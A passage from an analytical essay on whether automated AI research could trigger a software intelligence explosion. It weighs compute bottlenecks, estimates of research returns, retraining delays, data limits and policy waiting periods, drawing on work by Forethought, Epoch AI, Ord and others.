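The remainder includes experiments, generating synthetic data, and training models that the companies never release. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need less exploration because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't.

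Newer figures separate research from customer use but don't show how much of the research was experiments. Anthropic spent roughly $4.1 billion on computing power for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion on research compute that year, even though the final training run for GPT-5 used less computing power than the one for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that research used nearly three quarters of OpenAI's computing power in 2024, but that research and inference each used about half in 2025.

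AI systems that do research now compete with experiments for research compute. If the number of chips is fixed, using more of them to run these systems leaves fewer for testing the systems' ideas. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the starting share, but if it was 0.1%, it would have reached 10%.

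In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Its stock of chips had also grown a lot, so coding agents can't explain the whole increase. The same month, new security rules restricted work on its Astra model. Within a week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, though the figures don't measure how valuable those experiments were.

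### What wages and chip prices reveal

Heavy spending on experiments doesn't show whether more researchers could make up for fewer chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out by studying how four companies responded to changing prices. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023.

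A company that wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will use more of an input when its relative price falls. How much more depends on how easily that input replaces the other:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

K is the computing power used for research, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage, and r here is the price of computing power. If the price of computing power halves relative to wages, the company will use 2^σ times as much per employee, which is the same amount at σ = 0, twice as much at σ = 1 and six times as much at σ = 2.58.

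Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research staff was 2.58. Computing power had become far cheaper relative to staff, and the companies had increased their use of it per employee by an even larger factor. This evidence suggests that computing power and staff are good substitutes, and that a shortage of chips would not by itself prevent a software intelligence explosion.

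This model assumes that an experiment of a given size stays equally useful as the best models grow. If researchers need to test ideas on models close to the frontier, what matters is how many such tests they can afford. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments:

E = xK/T

T is the computing power used to train frontier models, and x is the factor by which extrapolating from smaller runs reduces the computing power an experiment needs. If a laboratory can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the standard error is 0.18, so the estimate is indistinguishable from 0. At σ = 0, additional researchers achieve nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also rises.

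A simplified example shows how the same history can support both results. Suppose that wages stay constant and the price of computing power falls tenfold, while frontier training runs and research compute per employee both grow a hundredfold. Measured in computing power, each employee's use rises a hundredfold as the price falls tenfold, so σ is 2. But each employee still runs the same number of near-frontier experiments, even though the price of an experiment has risen tenfold. The company apparently has no substitute for these experiments, so σ is 0 when they are the unit of measurement.

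Some statistical evidence favors the frontier-experiment model. If the baseline model were correct, accounting for training compute shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. However, the data for the frontier-experiment model are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute for each company and year, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant throughout the period, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong.

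Epoch AI's breakdown of the same year suggests a very different ratio, with about nine times as much computing power going to other research as to final runs. An incorrect ratio would matter only if companies changed the ratio as they grew, because a fixed ratio affects only the constant in the equation.

The other data are also rough, and there are only about two dozen observations. The staff counts include people who do no research, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the mix of chips at each company is partly guesswork. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, the baseline estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, while the frontier-experiment estimate hardly moved. They call these results qualitatively similar, but only the σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling. With equally weighted inputs, that ceiling would be roughly 300 times the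 starting speed, which is too high to matter early on.

The study can't establish σ, but it does show that the disagreement is about whether research needs experiments that grow with the largest models. Chips are a severe bottleneck if it does, and a much milder one if small experiments remain informative.

### Improvements that need large models

Small experiments can mislead because some improvements help mainly at large scale. *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, November 2025) examines this effect. According to Cunningham and colleagues' account of its results, algorithms for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text, have improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale. Over five years, these rates compound to about 8-fold and nearly 100-fold.

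A gap like this appears when the advantage of a new method grows with model size. Suppose an old method needs N calculations to reach some level of performance, and a new one needs only N^0.9. When N is 10 billion, the new method is ten times as efficient. When N is 10 billion times larger than that, the new method is a hundred times as efficient. A laboratory that trains only small models will see only part of the benefit.

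Forecasters usually assume that algorithms and training compute simply multiply, so that capability C equals A × T. Under that assumption, software can improve capability indefinitely on fixed chips. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with a deliberately extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T.

| Algorithmic efficiency A | Training compute T | Capability C |
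|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the laboratory can't train a model large enough to benefit. If training compute then grows tenfold, capability rises a hundredfold, as the unused improvements take effect. Automated researchers could therefore raise A enormously while the models they train barely improve.

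This also casts doubt on forecasts based on past progress, which happened while training compute was growing rapidly. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for efficiency returns assumes that efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year. If efficiency on a fixed stock of chips improved at the small-scale rate of 1.5-fold a year instead, the same calculation would give 0.47, well below the threshold for an explosion. The comparison is rough because the main source for Tadepalli's figure concerns the cost of running models, which may depend less on scale.

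But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that companies found improvements that help at large scale because they were building larger models. A company with a growing supply of chips has little reason to look for the best way to train on a fixed number. If the supply stopped growing, the company could focus its research on smaller runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The argument is reasonable, so 1.5-fold a year may understate what a determined search could achieve. But no one has yet shown that such a search would find improvements fast enough to sustain an acceleration.

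### Getting more from each experiment

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for experiments as well as for final models, and Forethought notes that they have done so historically. If a laboratory can train a model of a given ability with half the computing power, it can run twice as many experiments at that level. If the same improvement also doubles the number of AI researchers, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and a software intelligence explosion again requires only that r exceed 1.

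More efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips, but not if the experiments have to keep up with the frontier. An algorithm that halves the computing power needed for an experiment also halves the computing power needed for the final training run, and the company will probably use the saving to train a better model. Whitfill and Wu point out that the number of near-frontier experiments that fit on its chips then stays the same.

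Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that are an ever smaller fraction of a full run. The fraction has to keep shrinking, because experiments that are always a thousandth of full size grow as fast as the frontier does. He points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly over the previous decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. If those experiments were indispensable, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, but it didn't. This is good evidence against a σ of 0, but it doesn't show that progress would continue with a fixed supply of chips, since the improvements were still being applied to larger and larger models.

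AI can also choose better experiments, as Opus 5.5 did on TasteVal. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would speed up sixfold if everyone at a company were as good as its top employee rather than its median one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the researchers were judging a difference they see at work. The gain depends on how much of today's experimentation is wasted. If one experiment in five is worth running, perfect selection cuts the number of experiments by a factor of five at most.

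The gains from more efficient code are similarly limited. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of a chip's theoretical capacity and that reinforcement learning uses 5% to 20%. They say experiments tend to use less than final runs because chips sit idle between jobs, during debugging and after failures. AI is already good at checking runs and fixing such problems. Raising usage from 10% to 40% of capacity would let the same chips run four times as many experiments, but any further gain would be at most 2.5-fold.

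Each of these savings can delay the bottleneck, and their effects could multiply. Davidson thinks σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, which implies a maximum speedup of at least 32-fold. The exact value of σ within that range makes little difference until AI labour exceeds human labour by about five orders of magnitude. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

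One commenter argued that even this approach relies too heavily on the formula. If a company with today's researchers and an abacus applied a σ of about 0.7 to its own situation, it would conclude that the world's fastest chips could speed up its work only about fourfold. The example is a persuasive argument against using one value of σ over an enormous range, whether that value is optimistic or pessimistic.

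### Testing the objection

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise. They propose assigning computing budgets at random, which would avoid the main weakness of the price study, in which companies chose their own budgets. Repeating the experiments at several scales would show whether small runs identify the same improvements as large ones. Separating the effects of algorithms from those of data would show how much past "algorithmic" progress a laboratory could repeat without collecting new data.

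Published results remain scarce. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed a trial that randomises labour and experimental compute among the data they wanted from AI companies, and called existing estimates of σ inconclusive. Because such a trial is expensive, they suggest using AI agents in place of human teams. It would cost even less for a company to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

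The survey would be a useful start but could hardly distinguish the competing theories. With equally weighted inputs and no parallelization penalty, doubling the number of researchers speeds up work by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 47% if it is 2.58, a difference few managers could detect. With ten times the researchers, the speedups are 1.8-fold and 4.6-fold, so an experiment with agents should vary the number of agents at least tenfold. TasteVal is a partial substitute, but its single-chip experiments are far too small to show what happens near the frontier.

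### Buying more chips

A laboratory can increase its supply of chips. Better models attract more customers, and the revenue pays for more computing power, which produces better models. This loop could relieve the bottleneck, although it isn't a software intelligence explosion. At constant chip prices, it can sustain an acceleration on its own if 1% more computing power eventually brings in more than 1% more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues expect such economic loops to be slower than the software loop, and note that investors have paid for much of the spending so far.

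Anthropic's finances show how strong the loop has become. The company earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing power, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The $567 billion is the upper end of its commitments to future computing power and infrastructure. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

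The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. One company can grow faster than that by outbidding others, but not forever. If the leading laboratories used 30% of the world's AI chips and expanded fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would need every chip in existence within about two and a half years. Epoch AI therefore concludes that continued scaling would require the whole build-out to accelerate, and capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

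During a shortage, extra money can also raise prices instead of output, so that each dollar of revenue buys fewer experiments. According to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*, the rent for an H100 rose by around 30% between November 2025 and spring 2026, so the same budget rented 23% fewer of them. The ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its compute and infrastructure costs fell from 2.08 to 1.72 in the third quarter of 2026. The investment-research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic attributed the fall mainly to expensive short-term capacity.

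The bottleneck in AI chip production shifts as manufacturers expand capacity. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala found that advanced packaging, the process that joins processors and memory into one unit, limited production in late 2024. High-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processors busy, was the limit through 2025. By spring 2026, the three big memory manufacturers had sold most of that year's supply. Output can still rise quickly when a limit eases. The Google AI chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had twice the total computing power of those it shipped in the second quarter, partly because it moved to a more powerful design.

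Electricity supply is harder to expand as quickly. OpenAI's data centres used about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that tripled in each of the next two years, it would reach 17 gigawatts, enough for more than 13 million American homes. More efficient chips have let OpenAI's computing power grow faster than its power use. But the data centres still need sites and permission, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

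Companies try to avoid these limits by ordering years ahead. Anthropic's commitments include $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that becomes available between 2028 and 2031. Revenue from today's models can help pay for those chips, but companies may go through several generations of models before the chips are available for experiments.

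## Training time and data from the world

The number of model generations that fit into the wait for new chips depends on generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. The growth equation leaves this time out. It assumes that every improvement in software immediately makes AI researchers more productive, but if the improvement changes how a model trains, they don't benefit until a new model is trained. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this delay makes the equation's most dramatic result, infinite growth by a finite date, much harder to reach.

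### Shorter generations and bigger steps

If every generation doubles capability and takes three months, capability grows 16-fold a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. If capability still doubles but each generation takes half as long as the one before, the first takes three months, the second six weeks, the tenth about four hours and the twentieth 15 seconds. These times add up to no more than six months, so infinitely many generations fit into that period and capability becomes infinite.

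Bigger improvements per generation can't make capability infinite in a finite time if generations stay the same length. If capability starts at 10 and is squared every three-month generation, it reaches 10^16 after one year and 10^256 after two. That is far faster than exponential growth, but capability remains finite at every date because only finitely many generations have passed and each made a finite improvement. If generations shrink fast enough, small improvements are sufficient. In the halving example, adding one point of capability per generation would also lead to infinite capability within six months.

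Ord turns this into a theorem with two conditions. The generation times must add up to a finite total, and the improvements must add up to an infinite one. Exceeding one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for missing the other. The first is harder to meet because generation time has to fall rapidly towards zero. The table shows how many generations a company would complete under four assumptions, and how much capability would grow if it doubled with each generation.

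| Length of each generation | Completed after one year | After two years | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 months | 4 | 8 | Exponential |
| Halves, but never falls below 1 month | 9 | 21 | Accelerates, then exponential |
| 3 months divided by the generation's number | 30 | 1,673 | Faster than exponential, but always finite |
| Halves every time | Infinitely many | Infinitely many | Infinite after 6 months |

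In the third row, generation time does fall to zero, but too slowly for the total to stay finite.

That row is an example of the intermediate growth that Ord thinks forecasters have neglected. The growth equation can't produce it, since growth is exponential at r = 1 and becomes infinite by a finite date at any higher r. Ord describes a slightly different equation that can. If each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another, then dA/dt = kA log A. The logarithm of A then grows exponentially, so A grows very fast but never becomes infinite. Few continuous equations produce intermediate growth. When progress comes in separate generations, however, it is the normal result whenever the steps keep getting proportionally bigger and generation time can't fall to zero.

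A shrinking doubling time is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. In the squaring example, the first three-month generation contains 3.3 doublings, the second 6.6 and the third 13. The doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at three months.

### A delay in the growth equation

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a similar conclusion by adding a fixed delay D to the growth equation:

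dA/dt = c A(t)^(1−β) × (k A(t − D))^λ

Here c and k are constants. The AI researchers run on the software from D months ago because newer improvements are not yet in use, but the difficulty of finding further improvements depends on the newest software. Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay, however short, prevents efficiency from becoming infinite in finite time, no matter how large r is.

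The proof divides time into windows of length D. During each window, the AI researchers use software from the previous window. The level of that software is finite, so their effort and progress are finite too. The same reasoning applies to every later window. If r exceeds 1, growth is still faster than exponential, and in the long run the logarithm of A doubles every D × ln 2/ln r months.

With a delay of three months and r at 1.386, software efficiency, measured as a multiple of its starting level, eventually squares about every 6.4 months. It rises from ten times the starting level to a hundred times, then 10,000 times, then 100 million times. Without the delay, and with efficiency initially growing at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months, the same equation has it reaching infinity in less than 17 months. Li and colleagues offer these figures as illustrations, not forecasts. Their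 proof doesn't cover a loop in which some improvements take effect at once through a second channel.

The loop could still be fast under either result. If generations take a month and each doubles capability, capability grows 4,096-fold in a year. Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while generation time falls, settle into a much faster exponential once that time can't fall further, and then level off near a limit on capability. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress at the old pace into each year.

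Ord also warns that returns measured over a limited period can't establish which kind of growth is under way, because that depends on what happens later. One example is a forecast that Li and colleagues recall. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population, and the curve went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population growth rate had peaked within a decade of the forecast.

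### Retraining

Ord suggests that governments should require frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Few figures are public. Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) says that in early 2025 a frontier model took about three months to train, and one to two years passed between releases. Davidson argues that retraining would slow an acceleration in AI progress but not prevent it.

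He argues that a company can choose how to use a more efficient training method. If efficiency doubles, it can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Suppose software efficiency has to double five times before AI researchers improve it twice as fast. To make the whole loop twice as fast, the company must also halve the training time, which takes a sixth doubling, or 20% more doublings. If one doubling were enough to double the pace of research, retraining would raise the requirement to two, so retraining slows the most extreme scenarios the most.

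Davidson also simulated a sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while training still takes a long time. Software efficiency doubles roughly every month at first, and the company splits its computing power equally between research and continually retraining the AI. The table shows how many months pass before efficiency becomes infinite in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
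|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining roughly triples the time in the last column, compared with the 20% in the first calculation. The difference is mostly due to preparation, because a company that automates its research gradually will have been shortening its training runs along the way, while one that automates suddenly starts with a long run.

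In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden add the extra doubling to their larger forecast. The probability of at least three years of progress in one year is 56% without retraining and 57% with it. For ten years of progress in one, it is 17% without retraining and 19% with it. Retraining doesn't lower these probabilities because a company can reverse the trade when progress begins to slow. It can let its training runs grow longer again and use the efficiency for better models, which makes the slowdown gentler too.

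All these calculations either let training time shrink without limit or replace separate generations with continuous training, so they leave out the minimum training time that Ord considers likely. How much this omission matters depends on how long that minimum is. Halving a 100-day run five times leaves about three days. By then, software would be a billion times as efficient if its efficiency doubled six times for each halving, but only about a thousand times as efficient if it doubled twice. A three-day minimum would therefore hardly affect Davidson's central case, but could cut short the fastest scenarios. Training also requires a minimum number of sequential steps, which extra chips can't remove.

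### Improvements that skip the training run

A company can improve an existing model's work without training a new one. It can write better instructions, provide better tools, store the model's parameters at lower precision so it runs faster, or send easy tasks to a smaller model. Fine-tuning, a short additional round of training, also takes much less time than training from scratch. The delay theorem doesn't cover immediate channels of improvement like these. Forethought suggests that if these improvements are large enough, they could allow very fast acceleration even while training runs remain long.

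Ord doubts that they could go that far. An agent might redesign its scaffold, the program that supplies its tools and instructions, every few seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model inside stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips could take decades. The fastest loops each improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. If such changes can make a given model at most ten times as productive, they help every generation, but the company still has to wait for the next one.

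A government can also set a minimum generation time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a legal waiting period before a new frontier model may help to improve the next. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, the proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic, which Amodei runs, has adopted a 14-day wait of its own. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

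The delay formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of such waits. With r at 1.386, adding 14 days to a three-month delay lengthens the doubling time of the logarithm of efficiency from 6.4 to 7.4 months. Adding 90 days lengthens it to nearly 13 months. Research would continue during the waits, because the previous model could keep working.

A wait limits the number of generations but not how much each one improves. A 90-day wait allows about four generations a year, so capability would grow 16-fold in a year if each generation doubled it, and 10,000-fold if each multiplied it by ten. One restriction Ord lists is a limit on how much capability may increase per month. This would address the size of the improvements directly, but it would be harder to enforce because regulators can count days much more easily than they can measure capability.

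### Data that takes time to collect

A company may have to wait to train a better model, even if no law requires it to, because the model needs information that nobody has collected yet. Some of it is knowledge that experts use but have never written down. Some will come only from experiments, and some only from watching what happens when people use its current model.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) describes the dispute over how much this matters. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that the data bottleneck would slow recursive self-improvement from the start, because AI research itself relies on skills that people learn through experience, such as coordinating dozens of research projects and running enormous computing clusters. Chip production is harder still. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer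 TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, Reed thinks an AI would need months of recordings to begin learning the job, the first attempt would fail, and researchers would then have to work out how to use this new kind of data. He expects such delays to stretch the acceleration over several more years.

Feedback from the world can be hard to get because it is rare or slow. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, since a computer can play and score a game almost instantly. Self-driving cars have taken decades, even though their developers used a similar approach, because safety and practical constraints limit how quickly each round of testing can go. Using more cars helps developers find rare events sooner. If a dangerous situation comes up once in a million miles, a car averaging 30 miles an hour will meet it about once in four years of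 continuous driving, while a thousand cars will meet it about every day and a half. However, adding patients to a drug trial cannot show within a year how the drug affects ageing over sixty years.

AI research gets much of its feedback quickly, since a small training run can finish overnight. Other feedback takes longer, such as whether a model stays reliable over months of use or whether a new research direction was worth pursuing. A self-improvement loop can run much faster if it doesn't need this slower feedback.

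### How much past progress came from data

AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Cunningham and colleagues cite him among those who think that a lack of high-quality data could hold back capabilities. The usual measures of algorithmic efficiency don't separate progress in data from progress in algorithms. If a newer model needs less computing power partly because it learned from cleaner text and better worked examples, the improvement in data shows up as an improvement in algorithms. Davidson and Houlden explicitly include data in what they call software.

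If part of past progress depended on data that an automated laboratory couldn't obtain, forecasts based on all past progress are too high. For example, Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for efficiency returns would fall to about 0.54 if half of the efficiency doublings behind it depended on such data.

But data can improve without new information from outside. Picking the most useful documents from an existing collection is software work, and the best models already do tasks of this kind about as well as human experts. Paying thousands of doctors to write out their reasoning, by contrast, adds new information. So Millidge's claim could be correct without settling whether data is a bottleneck. Settling that would require knowing how much of the benefit from past data spending came from sorting existing data and how much came from collecting new data.

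Cunningham and colleagues also cite an opposing argument by Anson Ho and co-authors, who found in 2024 that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that it has the same effect as having more data. For example, if a new method learns as much from one example as an old one learned from two, switching to it is like doubling the company's data. On this view, better algorithms relieve a shortage of data. They can do this only for subjects on which the company already has some data.

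### Whether AI can make its own data

Davidson and others who expect fast progress reply that AI will produce most of the data it needs. In mathematics and programming, checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. A model can write a huge number of problems, attempt them, and keep only the solutions that pass the check to train its successor. It can also help build training environments, such as simulated workplaces or games, in which a model tries many actions and a program scores the results.

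Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which makes these environments for several frontier companies, told Transformer that teaching a model to resist malicious instructions requires an environment built by people who are very good at attacking models, and that few are available to hire. Companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, so a lack of money doesn't fully explain the shortage. McIntyre warned that anyone who goes too fast will "just produce slop". He thinks this may eventually change, and it would change quickly if models became better attackers than the people he hires.

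A more fundamental reply is that AI could learn to need less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less than self-driving cars needed. Davidson takes this as proof that much more efficient learning is possible, and expects automated researchers to discover how. If an AI can then learn law, medicine and video games quickly, it has probably found a general way of learning, and a small sample of real-world tasks might be enough to confirm that it works elsewhere. The 20 hours leave out the sixteen years the teenager has spent learning to see, move and predict what other people will do, but the comparison still shows that driving practice itself can be very brief.

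Sceptics answer that synthetic data fails where the need for it is greatest. To simulate a hospital or a building site realistically, a model must already understand how such a place works, which requires data from one. This is a good objection to relying on simulation alone, but a weaker one against a company that puts an imperfect model to work, records where it fails and trains the next one on the results. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their economic model, where growth caused by AI generates more data for AI. Like buying chips with revenue, the loop helps the company get past the bottleneck, but the pace depends on its customers.

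### Narrow and broad capabilities

The dispute is about two different outcomes, because the skills that sustain the loop may not be the ones that matter most elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues call the ability to improve algorithms a narrow capability and the ability to do economically useful work in general a broad one. Their condition for accelerating algorithmic efficiency includes only the narrow capability. An AI could therefore get better at AI research faster and faster while its usefulness elsewhere improved slowly.

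Broad capability accelerates only if it benefits enough from gains in efficiency. Let F be the percentage by which a 1% rise in efficiency changes the speed of further efficiency gains, including all the effects of better AI researchers. Efficiency accelerates if F exceeds 1. Let s be the percentage by which the same 1% rise changes the benefit that broad capability gets from efficiency. Broad capability accelerates only if F + s exceeds 1.

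Suppose F is 1.2 and s is −0.3, with s negative because a growing share of the remaining broad tasks depends on data that better algorithms can't supply. Once efficiency has risen a thousandfold, it is growing four times as fast as at the start. But each percentage gain in efficiency raises broad capability only an eighth as much, so broad capability is growing half as fast.

Ord points out that if an AI stops failing at some kind of task, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but this means only that it now succeeds every time. METR's time horizon is a similar measure, so he argues that it could in principle become infinite while an AI still lacked abilities that the tasks don't test. Ord suggests that an AI trained with current methods might not master work that no program can score, even with unlimited computing power.

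Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that their sharp division is a simplification. The easily checked tasks include much of mathematics and programming, so even a narrow acceleration would affect the economy, and some of the skills would probably carry over to other tasks. The division is also doubtful if Reed is right that AI research depends on judgement and experience. The self-improvement loop would then need some broad abilities, and a shortage of data for them would slow the narrow acceleration too.

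Recent results in mathematics show how much AI can do when its work is easy to check. In September 2026, as Li and colleagues recount, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in finite time when a smooth external force acts on it, and it has a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, many of them with Lean versions, and took down three the next day because of a sign error.

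Excellent performance in mathematics doesn't by itself show that AI systems are improving more slowly at other skills. If they were, the gap between tasks with and without a clear score would widen, and one of the few direct comparisons found that it didn't. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.0, the compute multiplier on Jaffe and Sherburn's test rose about eightfold when the scoring method was visible and more than ninefold when it was hidden. The test had only four problems, so the two increases are indistinguishable.

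The models in that test could still learn from their experiments within hours, whereas those in Baig and colleagues' study had to judge research proposals in advance. Slow feedback may therefore hold AI back more than the lack of an explicit score. If so, an automated laboratory would make its fastest progress on questions it can answer overnight, including many that nobody has written a scoring program for.

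## Improvements that get harder to find

Even a laboratory with quick feedback, plenty of chips and all the data it needs will usually make the easy improvements first, and the remaining ones take more work for the same gain. The exponent β in the growth equation represents this rising difficulty. The difficulty stops the self-improvement loop if it grows faster than the laboratory's ability to do research.

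### Maxwell's tiers

In *Why AI may not foom*, Maxwell describes each possible improvement by how much it multiplies performance and how much intellectual work it takes to find and build. The AI starts with the improvements that offer the most gain for the least work. Maxwell groups them in that order into tiers that each double the quality of the software. An AI whose software is twice as good works twice as fast, so its doubling time stays constant if each tier takes twice as much work as the last. Progress slows down if the work more than doubles and accelerates if it less than doubles.

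Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can then run two researchers.

| Work for each doubling compared with the last | Papers needed | Months needed | r |
|---|---|---|---|
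| 3 times | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| 2 times | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 times | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

Maxwell's question about the tiers therefore amounts to whether r, the return to research effort, exceeds 1. Even a loop that is slowing down can achieve a lot at first. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software still improves about thirtyfold within a year.

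### A doubling time of 58 years

Maxwell also estimated how long a doubling would take. He supposed that AI research began in 2000 and that an AI would match all the world's AI researchers combined in 2080. He measured software quality in years of research, so this AI would start at 80 and add one unit a year. Maxwell converted this 1.25% annual growth to a doubling time of about 58 years. The correct figure is 55, but the error is small compared with the gap between either figure and what happened.

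Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better pretraining algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, efficiency doubles every 7.6 months, nearly 90 times as fast as Maxwell's calculation implies. The comparison is reasonable because algorithmic efficiency measures nearly the same thing as Maxwell's "software quality". Maxwell defined intelligence as software quality multiplied by hardware, so doubling either one doubles intelligence.

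Maxwell's mistake was to assume that every year of research adds the same amount of quality. On that assumption, software would have improved only twofold between 2013 and 2026, but each year's improvements actually multiplied the earlier ones. The late date doesn't explain the error, because the same method would still give a doubling time of 21 years if the AI arrived in 2030 instead of 2080. Maxwell was right that an AI equal to the world's researchers would progress at their pace, but he badly underestimated that pace. Some of the researchers' progress came from rapid growth in staff and chips, which an AI on fixed hardware would not have.

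### Falling productivity and rising output

Economists have found diminishing returns to research in nearly every field they have studied. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that steady progress in fields from farming to semiconductors has required more and more research. Their best-known example is the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years for decades. By the 2010s, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

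Research productivity can fall for decades while r stays well above 1, so this decline isn't strong evidence against self-sustaining acceleration. Over those four decades, research staff doubled a little over four times and transistor counts doubled about 20 times, so r was about 5. Forethought gives similar figures for the cost of computing, about 7 for hardware in general and 5 for AI chips, though it warns that both may be too high. Chip companies had to hire the extra engineers because better transistors didn't supply them, but a more efficient AI model lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips.

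### Estimates of r

Most direct estimates for software come from Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, who compared growth in efficiency with growth in research effort. Eth and Davidson collected these estimates and added their own rough estimate for algorithms in general.

| Field | Estimate of r | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | One narrow task, unlike training a general model |
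| Linear programming | 1.1 | A mathematical method, not a system that learns |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | Counts researchers but not their quality, and covers training costs only |
| Learning by trial and error | 1.6 | Measures savings in data, not in computing power |
| Solving logic puzzles | 3.5 | Far from current AI research |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | Uses programming jobs and computer science degrees to stand for research effort |
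| Language models | As high as vision, or higher | Preliminary internal analysis with no published figure |
| AI software after full automation | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | Depends on a series of judgement calls |

The range for vision runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The last row is from Davidson and Houlden's forecast, published with Forethought. They start with 1.4 for vision and double it to 2.8, because a company can use more efficient training to make its AI more capable as well as cheaper. Improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools and prompts, raise the figure to 4. They then lower it to 3 because the stock of chips no longer grows, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer pick the easy improvements that appear with each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns will probably have worsened by 2030.

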